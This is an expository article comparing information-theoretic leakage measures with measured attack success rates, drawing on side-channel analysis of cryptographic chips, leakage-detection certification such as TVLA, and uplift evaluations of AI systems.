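# Information leakage and realised attack success as measures of dangerous AI capability

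## Two measures of what an attacker gains

Information leakage and realised attack success are two measures of how much a system helps someone who wants to misuse it. Information leakage is the amount by which an observation reduces an attacker's uncertainty about something secret or hazardous, usually measured in bits. Realised attack success is the share of actual attempts at an attack, or at a harmless stand-in for one, that reach a stated goal. Information theorists and cryptographers developed the first measure, largely to deal with side channels, which are unintended signals, such as running time or power consumption, that reveal something about a secret. The second comes from attack testing and randomised trials. People who evaluate artificial intelligence systems now use both to judge whether a model would make it easier to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

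The two measures do not necessarily move together. A system that leaks twice as many bits is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and a system that no tester managed to exploit may still leak a lot. The measures are related by inequalities that constrain the attacker in only one direction.

### A secret, an observation and an attacker

An attacker wants to learn a secret X, such as an encryption key. The attacker observes Y, which might be the time a chip takes to decrypt a message or the text of a chatbot's answer. Before seeing Y, the attacker assigns a probability to each possible value of X. The same setup can describe a hazardous task if X is the information the attacker lacks, such as which one of several hundred options works at some step of a procedure. It describes hazardous tasks less closely, because an attacker who knows the right option must still carry it out.

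Entropy measures the attacker's initial uncertainty about X. It is H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), summed over all the values of X, so a key that is equally likely to be any of 2⁶⁴ numbers has an entropy of 64 bits. The probabilities change once the attacker has seen Y. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the entropy of the revised probabilities, averaged over the possible values of Y. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). If a program prints the last five bits of a random 32-bit number, the uncertainty falls from 32 bits to 27, and the mutual information is 5 bits.

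One-guess success, the attacker's best chance of naming X in one try, is a different quantity calculated from the same probabilities. Before the observation, it is the probability of X's most likely value. Afterwards, the attacker picks the most likely value given the observed Y, and the average chance of being right is Σ max p(x)p(y|x), with the maximum over x and the sum over y. In the five-bit example, one-guess success rises from 2⁻³² to 2⁻²⁷. This calculation assumes an ideal attacker who knows every probability and has unlimited time to compute. Measuring a realised success rate requires someone to make actual attempts and count how many succeed.

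Uplift compares the success rate with the AI system, p₁, to the success rate with the best alternative, p₀. An evaluator can state it as a difference, p₁ − p₀, or as a ratio, p₁/p₀. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer the ratio, dividing the performance of people who have the AI by that of people who don't. The people without the AI keep their search engines and documentation, since a comparison with people who have no tools would overstate the uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that because a ratio has no units, it allows comparison across tasks with quite different scores.

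Ratios and differences can both mislead as measures of what an attacker gains. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) points out that a chance which rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ has grown by a factor of 2³⁰⁰ and is still negligible. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 is the same difference as a rise from 0.4 to 0.7, but only the first makes a nearly impossible attack practical. The paper also describes a program that reveals the password of one random user from a list of 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords. The chance of guessing the entire list rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, while the chance of getting into any one account rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to certainty. The ratio is 2¹⁰ in both cases. The paper suggests a rough rule that a leak is significant only if the ratio and the difference are both large. The same rule seems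 sensible for uplift. A ratio is nearly impossible to interpret without its baseline, because a fivefold gain might raise people's success rate from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent or from 10 percent to 50 percent.

A baseline success rate of zero makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this and treat an infinite ratio as a flag for a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. But a real test can't establish that the true baseline is zero. If twenty unaided people all fail, for example, the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 percent at the usual 95 percent level. A single success in the aided group would then produce an infinite ratio from very little evidence.

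### What a small leak rules out

Robert Fano derived the basic link between leakage and error in the early 1950s. In the form that Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give for M equally likely secrets, the probability P of a wrong guess satisfies, in bits,

P ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M.

To see why the inequality holds, suppose a third party knows the attacker's guess and wants to learn the true secret. They need at most one bit to learn whether the guess is right. If it is wrong, which happens with probability P, they need at most another log₂ M bits to identify the secret. The uncertainty that remains after the guess is therefore at most 1 + P log₂ M bits. The uncertainty at the start was log₂ M bits, so the guess contains at least log₂ M − 1 − P log₂ M bits of information about the secret. The guess cannot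 contain more information about the secret than the observation it was based on, so I must be at least this large too. Rearranging gives the inequality.

An attacker who gets 3 bits of information about a 64-bit key will guess wrong at least 93.75 percent of the time, whatever method they use. Being right half the time takes at least 31 bits, and being right 99 times in 100 takes more than 62. If the attacker collects several observations that are independent of one another once the secret is fixed, the total leak is at most the sum of the individual leaks. An attacker who learns little from each observation therefore needs some minimum number of them. Cryptographers use this reasoning to bound the recovery of keys from power measurements.

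The derivation gives no lower bound on the attacker's success. A program that printed 54 of the 64 bits would leave the attacker a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the rest in one try. The inequality is also weaker when the attacker's prior knowledge is good. Scarlett and Cevher note that for very uneven priors the standard form can be too weak to use, because log₂ M then far exceeds the initial uncertainty. Passwords are a familiar example, since people do not choose them uniformly.

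### Two programs and a 64-bit secret

Geoffrey Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) shows that mutual information can badly misrank two leaks. Its examples work for secrets of various lengths; here the secret is a random 64-bit number. Program A prints the secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. Program B always prints the last 9 bits of the secret.

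Seven times in eight, program A prints 1, and the attacker learns only that the secret is not a multiple of 8, which is about 0.19 bits of information. One time in eight, the attacker learns all 64 bits. The average leak is 7/8 × 0.19 + 1/8 × 64, or about 8.17 bits. Program B leaks exactly 9 bits, so it is the worse leak by mutual information.

An attacker gains far more from program A than from program B. Against A, one guess succeeds with probability about 1/8, because A reveals the whole secret that often. Against B, 55 bits remain unknown, so one guess succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁵, or roughly one chance in 36 quadrillion. Mutual information doesn't show this difference because it averages the cases where A reveals everything with the cases where it doesn't.

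Fano's inequality holds for both programs. It caps the success rate at about 14.3 percent for A, whose actual rate is 12.5 percent, and at about 15.6 percent for B, whose actual rate is practically zero. Smith concludes that nobody can strengthen the inequality much in general, since A's actual rate is so close to the cap. Any bound that takes only mutual information as input must be high enough to cover programs like A, so it will overstate the danger from programs like B.

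Smith adds a third program, C, which always prints the first 61 bits of the secret and conceals the last three. Its one-guess success is 1/8, the same as A's, but it leaks 61 bits of mutual information, compared with 8.17 for A. Which program is worse depends on the attacker's situation. An attacker who gets eight guesses is certain to find the secret with C, but does little better with A than with one guess. If one wrong guess sets off an alarm, A may be worse, because the attacker can tell when A has revealed the secret and guess only then. Smith concedes that no single number will rank all such threats, but defends one-guess success as a concern basic enough to build on.

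### Maximal leakage

Smith's remedy was to measure a leak by how much it improves the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. The leak in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the observation multiplies that chance. Program A raises the chance from 2⁻⁶⁴ to about 2⁻³, a leak of about 61 bits, and program B raises it from 2⁻⁶⁴ to 2⁻⁵⁵, a leak of 9 bits.

*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) allows for an attacker who wants something other than X itself. For example, someone who records the timing of keystrokes on a network wants the password, not the timings, and the network's designer may not know how the two are related. The paper therefore considers every target that depends on X, including those that depend on it partly by chance, and defines maximal leakage by the largest gain the attacker can make on any of them. A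 maximal leakage of L bits multiplies the attacker's chance of guessing any target correctly by at most 2^L, and some targets come arbitrarily close to that limit.

Although the definition ranges over infinitely many targets, it reduces to a simple formula. For each possible output y, the formula takes the highest probability that any value of x gives to y, then adds these probabilities over all outputs and takes the logarithm: L = log₂ Σ max p(y|x). The result does not depend on the prior probabilities of X, except that values of zero probability are excluded. This is useful because an evaluator seldom knows what an attacker already believes. Issa and colleagues also prove that the figure stays the same if the attacker chooses the target after seeing the output, needs only an approximate answer, has several guesses, or seeks some other kind of gain. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) extends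 the approach from a single guess to the number of guesses an attacker needs.

| Program | Output | Mutual information | Fano's cap on success | One-guess success | Maximal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the secret if divisible by 8, otherwise 1 | 8.17 bits | 14.3% | about 1/8 | about 61 bits |
| B | the last 9 bits | 9 bits | 15.6% | 2⁻⁵⁵ | 9 bits |
| C | all but the last 3 bits | 61 bits | 96.9% | 1/8 | 61 bits |

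Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information, and it can be larger by any factor. For example, if a secret is one fair bit and an observation copies it correctly 60 percent of the time, an attacker can guess the secret half the time without the observation and 60 percent of the time with it. The chance of success grows by a factor of 1.2, which corresponds to 0.26 bits of maximal leakage. The mutual information is only 0.029 bits. Converting that to a multiplier would give a gain of 2 percent, but the attacker's actual gain is 20 percent.

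Wu, Wagner and Suh (2020), in *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric*, checked whether gaps of this kind appear in realistic side channels. They modelled an eavesdropper who times the decryptions of a server that uses RSA, a standard encryption scheme. In a simple implementation, the running time reveals how many 1s the 1,024-bit private key contains, so the server adds a random delay as protection. Mutual information was below the attacker's true gain across the levels of protection they tried. They found the same result with measured running times from a widely used arithmetic library, using 16-bit keys, which are short enough to time exhaustively. When keys are chosen uniformly at random and the key fully determines the running time before any protection is added, maximal leakage exactly equals the attacker's gain.

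Issa and colleagues also define a conditional form of maximal leakage, which counts only what an attacker gains beyond the side information they already hold. Uplift has the same structure, since its baseline is the best alternative rather than a blind guess. The similarity does not extend to tasks that require more than knowing the answer.

### Why the ceiling is empty for free text

Maximal leakage is at most the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. A system that answers only yes or no therefore leaks at most one bit per answer, so one answer can at most double the attacker's chance of success, whatever the question and whoever asks it. To establish this guarantee, the evaluator only has to count the possible outputs.

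For a chatbot, this argument puts no useful limit on an attacker's success. On the conservative assumption that only 1,000 words are plausible at each position, a thirty-word answer can take 1,000³⁰ forms, or about 2²⁹⁹, so the count permits a leak of 299 bits. Such a leak could multiply the attacker's chance of success by up to 2²⁹⁹. Since no probability can exceed 1, that bound excludes something only if the chance started below 2⁻²⁹⁹. Someone who needs to know which of 500 candidate answers is correct starts at 1 in 500 and reaches certainty with about 9 bits. Measuring the gain as a difference does not help either. Issa and colleagues show that the chance can rise by at most 1 − 2^−L, where L is the leak in bits, and that this limit is informative only when L is smaller than the secret's min-entropy, which is the logarithm of one over the probability that the best blind guess is correct.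 At 299 bits, the limit allows the chance to rise practically all the way from 0 to 1.

The true leakage may be far below 299 bits. Most of those bits would concern phrasing, and a model that gives the same refusal for every secret leaks nothing. To measure the true leakage, an evaluator needs the probability of each output under each value of the secret. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to estimate maximal leakage from data grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, so no experiment could come close to collecting enough samples for 2²⁹⁹ outputs.

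### Errors in opposite directions

A leakage bound holds against every attacker its model covers, including one with perfect knowledge and unlimited time, so it can be valid and still exaggerate the danger. Even an exact leakage figure can exaggerate it. In the RSA example with no protection, the running time takes one of 1,025 values and the maximal leakage is just over 10 bits. The attacker's chance of guessing the key grows a thousandfold, but only to about 2⁻¹⁰¹⁴.

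Adding up bits over many queries exaggerates the attacker's gain further. Smith compares a password check, which tests whether the secret equals a given number, with a test of whether the secret is at least a given number. Each test has two possible answers and leaks one bit by his measure. Sixty-four well-chosen comparisons reveal a 64-bit secret completely, while 64 password checks can do little more than rule out 64 numbers. The bits add up to 64 in both cases, so an evaluator who looked only at the total would treat an ordinary login page as if it revealed the whole secret.

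Smith acknowledges that his framework assumes the worst case, in which an attacker can extract whatever the output determines, however much computation that takes. An RSA public key determines the private key, so under this assumption it leaks everything, yet RSA is useful because extracting the private key takes too long. Usable information addresses this by counting only what an attacker with stated limits can exploit. The worst-case assumption can also hide danger. A service that factored large numbers would reveal nothing new to an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could factor them unaided, but it would let a real attacker who has somebody's public key recover the private key. A leakage bound is therefore useful only to the extent that it reflects the attacker's actual limits and covers the channels the attacker can use.

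When attack tests are wrong, they usually understate the danger. If testers fail, the system may be safe, or the testers may have been unskilled, hurried, or unfamiliar with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues list conditions that could change the outcome: training with the model, better tools around it, more computation per answer, fine-tuning for the task, and repeated use that lets people learn. A success is much more informative than a failure because it proves that the attack is possible. It doesn't prove that such attacks are common or that the attacker needed the AI.

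A low bound can therefore show that a system is safe if the assumptions behind the bound hold, and a successful attack can show that it is exploitable. When the bound is high and the attack fails, the system could be either safe or dangerous. This is the case for every failed attack on a chatbot that writes free text, because the bound from counting outputs is always high. Any further evidence then has to come from the quality of the attempts. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend that experimenters decide in advance the smallest uplift that would matter, then recruit enough people to detect it 95 percent of the time. Finding no significant difference would not be enough to call a model safe. The experimenters would also have to show that the uplift lies within limits they had set beforehand.

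## Recovering secret keys from a device's power consumption

Researchers have compared leakage with realised attack success most closely in cryptographic hardware, where they can measure both on the same chip. A chip draws slightly more or less power depending on the data it handles. Someone who records the power while the chip encrypts messages can often recover the secret key, even if the cipher has no known mathematical weakness.

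The usual example is AES, a widely used cipher. Its shortest key has 128 bits, which the chip handles as 16 bytes. Early in the calculation, the chip combines each key byte with a byte of the message and looks up the result in a public table, the S-box. Suppose the chip draws slightly more power for every 1 in the byte it finds there. For each of the 256 possible values of a key byte, an attacker who knows the messages can calculate how many 1s the lookup would produce for each message and compare these predictions with the recorded power. The predictions for the right value rise and fall with the measurements, while those for wrong values mostly don't. Repeating this for all 16 bytes means testing 16 × 256 = 4,096 candidates, compared with 2¹²⁸ for guessing the whole key at once.

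Each recorded encryption gives the attacker one trace. Without noise, a trace would reveal about 2.54 bits of a key byte, which is the entropy of the number of 1s in a random byte. Real traces contain noise from the measuring equipment and the chip's other activity. If the standard deviation of the noise is about twelve times the effect of a single 1, a trace reveals about 0.01 bits, and the attacker needs hundreds of traces.

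### Grading the device and the attacker separately

Before 2009, laboratories typically reported whether a particular attack had recovered a key from a particular device. Standaert, Malkin and Yung (2009), in *A Unified Framework for the Analysis of Side-Channel Key Recovery Attacks*, objected that an attack could fail either because the device was secure or because the attacker was unskilled. They compared the device to a transmitter that gives off information whether or not anyone is listening, and the attacker to a receiver that decodes the signal well or badly. They therefore proposed one measure for the device and others for the attacker.

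The measure for the device is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the key byte that remains after q traces. It doesn't depend on how an attacker uses the traces. To grade the attacker, Standaert and colleagues assume that an attack ranks all candidates from most to least likely. The success rate of order o is the probability that the right key is among the first o candidates. Guessing entropy is the average position of the right key in the ranking, or the average number of candidates the attacker has to try. Both figures apply to an attacker with stated limits on computing time, memory and number of traces.

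Two imaginary attacks show why the order matters. Attack 1 ranks the right byte first 60 percent of the time and otherwise leaves it at a random place in the list. Attack 2 always ranks it among the first four, with equal chances for each place. Attack 1 looks much better at order 1, where its success rate is 60 percent against 25 percent for attack 2, but its guessing entropy is about 52 against 2.5. Someone who uses attack 2 on all 16 bytes is left with 4¹⁶ possible keys, or about 4.3 billion, and can check them all on an ordinary computer. Taking attack 1's top candidate for each byte gets all 16 right about once in 3,500 tries.

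Standaert and colleagues prove that lower conditional entropy always means a higher success rate when there are only two candidate keys and the noise follows a normal distribution. With more candidates, the relationship also depends on how the power levels for the different keys are spaced, and they found no rule that holds for every device.

In one example, a toy cipher with a 4-bit key runs on two devices. The first device has four power levels, each shared by four of the 16 possible values inside the chip. The second has five levels, but nine of the values share one of them. The first leaks more, leaving 2 bits of uncertainty after one noiseless trace compared with 2.16 for the second. Yet an attacker with a single trace succeeds only 4 times in 16 against the first, compared with 5 in 16 against the second. With more than two traces, the first device is the easier one to break.

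This is some defence of mutual information against Smith's criticism that it misranks leaks. Smith's measure, the improvement in one-guess success, would rank the two devices wrongly for anyone who can collect several traces, as power attackers normally can. Such rankings are also fragile. When Standaert and colleagues added noise, the second device became the leakier one, with 3.22 bits of uncertainty left compared with 3.42 for the first, and with enough traces, attacks on it also succeeded more often. They advised comparing devices by conditional entropy and always reporting measured success rates for actual attacks as well.

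### A minimum number of traces for any attack

Ten years later, de Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues (2019), in *Best Information is Most Successful*, connected the two kinds of measure with a bound that applies to every attack. Their Theorem 1, which follows from Fano's inequality, is

H(K) − (1 − P) log₂(2ⁿ − 1) − H₂(P) ≤ q · I.

K is the part of the key under attack, n is its length in bits, P is the probability that the attacker's guess is right, and q is the number of traces. I is the mutual information between one measurement and the value it would have had without noise. H₂(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P.

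The left side is the amount of information the attacker needs, and the right side is the most that q traces can provide. The left side is slightly more exact than the earlier form of Fano's inequality, mainly because it uses H₂(P) bits instead of a full bit for the uncertainty about whether the guess is right.

For a key byte, H(K) is 8 bits. At a success rate of 90 percent, the second term is 0.1 × log₂ 255, or about 0.80 bits, and H₂(0.9) is about 0.47 bits, so the left side is about 6.73 bits. If each trace provides 0.01 bits, any attack needs more than 673 traces to reach that success rate. A 50 percent success rate requires at least about 300 traces, and a 99 percent rate requires about 784. At P = 1/256 the left side is zero, because a blind guess succeeds at that rate without any traces.

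An evaluator can use the theorem without knowing exactly how the chip leaks. When the noise is normally distributed, I is at most ½ log₂(1 + SNR), where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the useful signal divided by the variance of the noise. An evaluator can estimate this ratio directly from the traces. De Chérisey and colleagues also derive a minimum for the guessing entropy. For example, at a ratio of 1/8, forty traces provide at most about 3.4 bits, so at least 4.6 bits of uncertainty remain and the attacker needs at least 8.9 tries per byte on average. One wrong byte makes the whole key wrong, and the attacker can't check the bytes one at a time, so De Chérisey and colleagues put the average search for all 16 bytes at 1.6 × 10¹⁵ tries or more.

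They then compared their bound with a simulated attack. The simulated chip leaked one bit of the S-box output at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10⁻⁵, and the attacker wanted a 90 percent success rate. An earlier bound by Duc, Faust and Standaert, which also holds for every attack, showed only that the attacker would need at least 4 traces. The new bound raised that minimum to 1.3 million. The best possible attack, by someone who knows exactly how the chip leaks, took 1.5 million.

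The figure of 1.3 million comes from a curve that De Chérisey and colleagues fitted to simulated values of the mutual information, so it is not strictly a proven minimum. The inequality they proved gives about 930,000 traces at the same signal-to-noise ratio. That is still within a factor of two of the best attack, whereas the earlier bound was too low by a factor of several hundred thousand. However, Duc and his colleagues mainly wanted to show how quickly an attack becomes harder as designers add layers of protection, not to predict trace counts.

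The formula fit real measurements less closely. De Chérisey and colleagues used traces from the DPA Contest, a public competition in breaking a chip that ran DES, an older cipher with a 56-bit key. DES has eight S-boxes, each of which depends on six bits of the key at a time. The formula predicted that a 99 percent success rate would take at least 107 to 243 traces, depending on the S-box. A simple attack took between 190 and 450 traces, or 1.2 to 2.3 times the predicted minimum for each S-box. Two contestants who attacked the same part of the calculation needed 267 and 272 traces for the whole key, close to the predicted minimum of 243 for the hardest S-box.

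But the winner of the contest needed only 45 traces on average. The formula assumed an attacker who uses one point in each trace, whereas the winner combined three points from the beginning of the encryption with three from the end. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because using more points can lower the minimum. De Chérisey and colleagues show that adding a second point raises the signal-to-noise ratio for the first S-box from 0.144 to 0.228 and lowers its minimum from 112 traces to 73. Still, a designer who had assumed that 243 encryptions were safe would have been wrong.

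### What makes a bound tight or loose

The bound is loose partly because it adds up the information from separate traces. The right side of the theorem keeps growing with the number of traces, q, although a key byte contains only 8 bits and later traces partly repeat earlier ones. This repetition matters little while the attacker knows little about the byte, but a lot once they are nearly certain of it. De Chérisey and colleagues therefore give a second bound that levels off at 8 bits and works better for success rates close to 100 percent.

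The bound also depends on how the information is spread over the key. If a chip revealed only the same few bits of the key every time, collecting more traces would not help the attacker find the rest, but the sum would keep rising. The S-box prevents this because two different key bytes produce different outputs for most messages. Every trace therefore gives a little information about the whole byte, and enough traces will single it out. In this setting the two measures agree well. *One for all* reports a similar link for attacks that use one point of the trace: several popular methods are essentially equivalent if the attacker makes the same assumptions about the chip, and mutual information is related to the number of traces they need.

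The agreement no longer holds when the designer adds masking, a common protection. For each encryption, the chip draws a new random number, called the mask, and splits every sensitive value into two shares, such as the mask itself and the value combined with the mask. Either share alone is random and reveals nothing about the value, so an attacker has to use the leaks from both shares together.

*Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested the 2019 bound on a simulated chip of this kind. For a 95 percent success rate at one noise level, the bound required at least 12 traces, but the best attack needed about 800. The bound was so low because *I* includes information about everything that affects the power consumption, and most of that information is now about the random mask and doesn't help the attacker. Each trace contains up to about 0.6 bits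 of information counted this way, and the attacker needs about 7.3 bits, which gives the bound of 12 traces.

Cheng and colleagues replaced I with the information that the traces contain about the sensitive value itself, which can never exceed 8 bits. The new bound was 720 traces, about 90 percent of the number that the best attack needed. On average, each trace therefore provides about 0.01 bits of information about the key byte. However, the new quantity has no simple formula. They estimated it by simulating a million random cases, with full knowledge of how their simulated chip leaks.

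### Measuring leakage with an imperfect model

To calculate mutual information, an evaluator needs the true probability of each power reading for each key, which nobody knows for a real chip, not even the manufacturer. The evaluator has to measure a sample device many times, build a statistical model of its leakage, and calculate from the model. The model will contain errors from the limited number of measurements and from wrong assumptions, such as that the noise is normally distributed. Chips from the same batch also differ slightly, so a model of one fits another less well.

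Renauld and colleagues introduced perceived information in 2011 to deal with this problem. It is the amount of information that someone can extract from the real device with the help of an imperfect model:

PI = H(K) + Σ p(k) Σ p(l|k) log₂ p̂(k|l).

Here k runs over the keys and l over the power readings, p is the true probability, and p̂ is the probability that the model assigns to the key given the reading. The evaluator doesn't have to know p, because averaging over fresh traces from the device estimates the expectation under p. Perceived information equals mutual information if the model is perfect and is lower if the model is wrong.

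In the earlier example, an observation copies a fair bit correctly 60 percent of the time, which leaks 0.029 bits of mutual information. An evaluator whose model puts the accuracy at 55 percent will measure a perceived information of about 0.022 bits. One whose model puts it at 90 percent will get about −0.42 bits, because the model overstates the accuracy so much that the evaluator would do better to ignore the observation. A low or negative value can therefore mean that the device leaks little or that the evaluator's model is poor. The separation between device and attacker that Standaert and colleagues wanted is incomplete in practice, because the only available measure of the device depends on the evaluator's skill at modelling it.

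In 2019, Bronchain and colleagues introduced hypothetical information, the information a device would leak if the evaluator's model were exactly right. *What is Perceived Information?*, a tutorial from the university research group CESCA Lab, presents it as an upper bound, so that the true mutual information lies between the perceived and hypothetical information. A wide gap between them means that the model needs more data.

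Hypothetical information can be lower than the true information, so it isn't always an upper bound. In the example above, the evaluator who believes in 55 percent accuracy would calculate a hypothetical information of 0.007 bits, when the true figure is 0.029. The bound does hold on average if the model is a table of the observed frequencies, because such a table includes chance patterns in the data, which tend to exaggerate the leak. It may not hold for models that understate the leak. In CESCA Lab's own demonstration, perceived information was slightly higher than hypothetical information at some points of the trace, and the tutorial doesn't explain why. An underconfident model would produce that result, though there may be other causes.

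### Certification by a statistical test

Companies that sell cryptographic hardware usually want it certified, but testing laboratories have limited time. Some certification schemes therefore test for any sign of leakage instead of trying to recover a key. The best-known method is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), which the company Cryptography Research presented in 2011.

In its basic form, the tester keeps the key fixed and records one set of traces while the device encrypts the same message repeatedly, and another while it encrypts random messages. At each point in time, the tester compares the average power in the two sets by calculating

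t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m is the average of a set, s² its variance and n the number of traces in it. The device fails if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5 at any point, and if a repetition with separate traces shows a difference in the same direction at the same point. On a device with no leak, a single comparison exceeds the threshold by chance about once in 100,000 times.

The international standard ISO/IEC 17825 adopted a version of TVLA in 2016, and FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic products, refers to it. *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* (Whitnall and Oswald, 2019) found that the 2016 standard did not properly control either false alarms or missed leaks. False alarms are the main worry when a laboratory wants to show that a device is vulnerable, and missed leaks are the main worry when it wants to show that the device is secure.

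False alarms accumulate because the tester makes a comparison at each of a trace's thousands of points. Whitnall and Oswald read the 2016 standard as accepting a 5 percent risk in each comparison, far more than the original TVLA. Repeating the test reduces the risk to about 0.125 percent per point, but a device with no leak would still fail about 71 percent of the time if its trace had 1,000 independent points. Neighbouring points are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. The cryptographer Saarinen instead describes the 2016 rules as using a fixed threshold of 4.5, but agrees that they were statistically flawed because they ignored the number of comparisons.

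Missed leaks are a worse problem for anyone who relies on a device passing the test. The standard asked for 10,000 traces at its security level 3 and 100,000 at level 4, whatever the device. By Whitnall and Oswald's formula, a tester needs about 1.1 million traces for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations at the 4.5 threshold. Statisticians call this effect very small, but Whitnall and Oswald note that such effects matter more here than in medicine or psychology, because traces are easy to collect and the stakes are high.

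Some engineers nevertheless treat a pass as proof of security. *POLARIS* (2025), which presents a tool for reducing power leaks, describes a device as protected with 99.999 percent confidence if t stays within 4.5 of zero. This mistakes the chance that a point with no leak will pass, which is roughly 99.999 percent, for the chance that a device that passes is protected. A point that leaks, with a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, would also pass in about 99.997 percent of tests with 10,000 traces. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), on protecting chips that run neural networks, similarly treats a device that passes as secure against first-order attacks, which use one point of the trace at a time. That claim is narrower, but it still assumes that the test used enough traces to find any leak.

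Whitnall and Oswald repeated their warning in a companion paper, *A Cautionary Note Regarding the Usage of Leakage Detection Tests* (2019), and asked evaluators to state the limits of their methods when reporting results. The second edition of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), accepts much of this warning. Its introduction states that the tests can give at most "low to medium" assurance because the tester treats the device as a closed box, and that attackers with more resources may still succeed against a device that has passed.

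Recent work has mostly tried to fix the statistics. In *The Price of Peeking*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) studied the common laboratory habit of checking the result while traces are still coming in and using it to decide whether to stop. Each check is another chance for a false alarm. They took traces from a chip running ML-KEM, a new encryption standard, and assigned them to groups at random, so there was no real leak to find. With repeated checks, the 4.5 threshold gave false alarms in 2.7 to 12.9 percent of trials, compared with 0 to 4.7 percent with a single check at the end.

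Their alternative treats the test as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on which trace belongs to which group. If there is no leak, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every pair of traces and stop at any time, and the total risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5 percent. In exchange, the method needs more traces when the leak is faint. On artificial data, it needed 1.68 to 2 times as many as a test with a fixed sample size. On recordings with a strong leak, it typically stopped after 2 to 8 percent of the 4,096 traces. All the recordings came from one device, and Feretzakis and Papaspyridis make no claim about whether anyone could recover the key.

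Other researchers want to replace the t-test itself. In a talk about timing attacks, Kario (2025) advised against the ordinary t-test because successive measurements are not independent, and recommended tests that compare measurements in pairs. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) proposes the Anderson-Darling test, which compares the whole distribution of values in two sets and can therefore detect differences that leave the average unchanged. However, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis cite a 2026 comparison by Chowdhury and Oswald in which classical tests of single points, corrected for the number of comparisons, were among the most robust. Better statistics will reduce false alarms and missed leaks, but they don't measure what an attacker could do with a real leak.

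### Failing without an attack, and passing without security

A device can fail a leakage test even though nobody could recover its key. For example, the chip has to read in each message, and reading the same message every time may use a different average amount of power than reading random ones. The test can detect this difference, but the attacker usually knows the messages already, so this doesn't help them find the key. TVLA reduces the problem by choosing fixed messages that produce particular values partway through the calculation, but an automatic pass-or-fail rule doesn't check where a difference comes from.

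A leak about the key may also be too small to use. Suppose each trace reveals 0.001 bits of each key byte, and the device changes its key after every 1,000 encryptions. A laboratory that keeps the key fixed and collects 100,000 traces would almost certainly detect this leak if it showed up as a difference in averages. An attacker in the field gets at most 1,000 traces for any one key, and so at most 1 bit per byte. By Theorem 1, their chance of guessing a given byte is then at most about 22 percent, and they need all 16 bytes. About 112 of the 128 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the attacker would have to search more than 10³³ keys on average. Whitnall and Oswald point out more generally that a tester with enough traces will always find some difference, so someone has to decide how large a difference matters.

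A program has also passed a leakage test and still been broken. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI published an AES program that used two kinds of masking and shuffled the order of its operations. Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues report in *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies* that a TVLA-style assessment found no sign of leakage in up to 100,000 measurements. Bronchain and Standaert then attacked the program with equipment worth a few thousand euros. With fewer than 2,000 measurements, they narrowed the 128-bit key to fewer than 2³² candidates, which an ordinary computer can search.

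The test missed the leak because it compared averages one point at a time, and the protections were designed to keep those averages the same. Bronchain and Standaert used many points together and dealt with each protection separately. Some of the points were much more revealing than the main calculation, with a signal-to-noise ratio above 10 compared with about 0.1. Collecting more traces for the same test might eventually have shown something, but the laboratory would have learned more by looking for a different kind of leak. In *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, Standaert (2017) recommends a more modest use for this family of tests: helping to determine a device's "security order", a measure of how complicated a statistic the attacker needs to reveal the secret.

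### Certification by attack

Common Criteria, the main international scheme for certifying smart cards, requires the laboratory to attack the device. An industry group called JHAS keeps a confidential list of attacks that the laboratory must try. If an attack works, the laboratory rates its difficulty by adding up points for the time it took and the attackers' expertise, knowledge of the device, access to it and equipment. The rating also depends on whether they had open samples, which are copies of the device that they could program or whose secrets they already knew. The laboratory scores finding the attack and carrying it out separately, because an attack that takes experts months to find may be easy to repeat.

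The results count towards one of five levels of vulnerability assessment, from resistance to basic attackers at level 1 to resistance to attackers with high potential at level 5. Azouaoui and colleagues warn against confusing these with the scheme's better-known Evaluation Assurance Levels, which run from 1 to 7. A higher assurance level means that evaluators checked the manufacturer's claims more rigorously, but the device isn't necessarily harder to break.

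Unlike a success rate, a rating of this kind distinguishes an attack that took a student an afternoon from one that took specialists with the circuit diagrams a year, and that difference matters to a bank that issues cards. The rating also avoids the main weakness of leakage tests, because a successful attack shows that the leak is usable. But it brings back the problem that Standaert and colleagues started with, since a laboratory whose attacks all fail may lack skill. Guilley (2015) described the choice between the two approaches in similar terms: a standard test is reproducible, while an evaluation leaves room for invention but depends on the evaluator's skill. Whitnall and Oswald add that trying every known attack is becoming unsustainable as the list grows, and that outsiders can't judge a list they aren't allowed to see.

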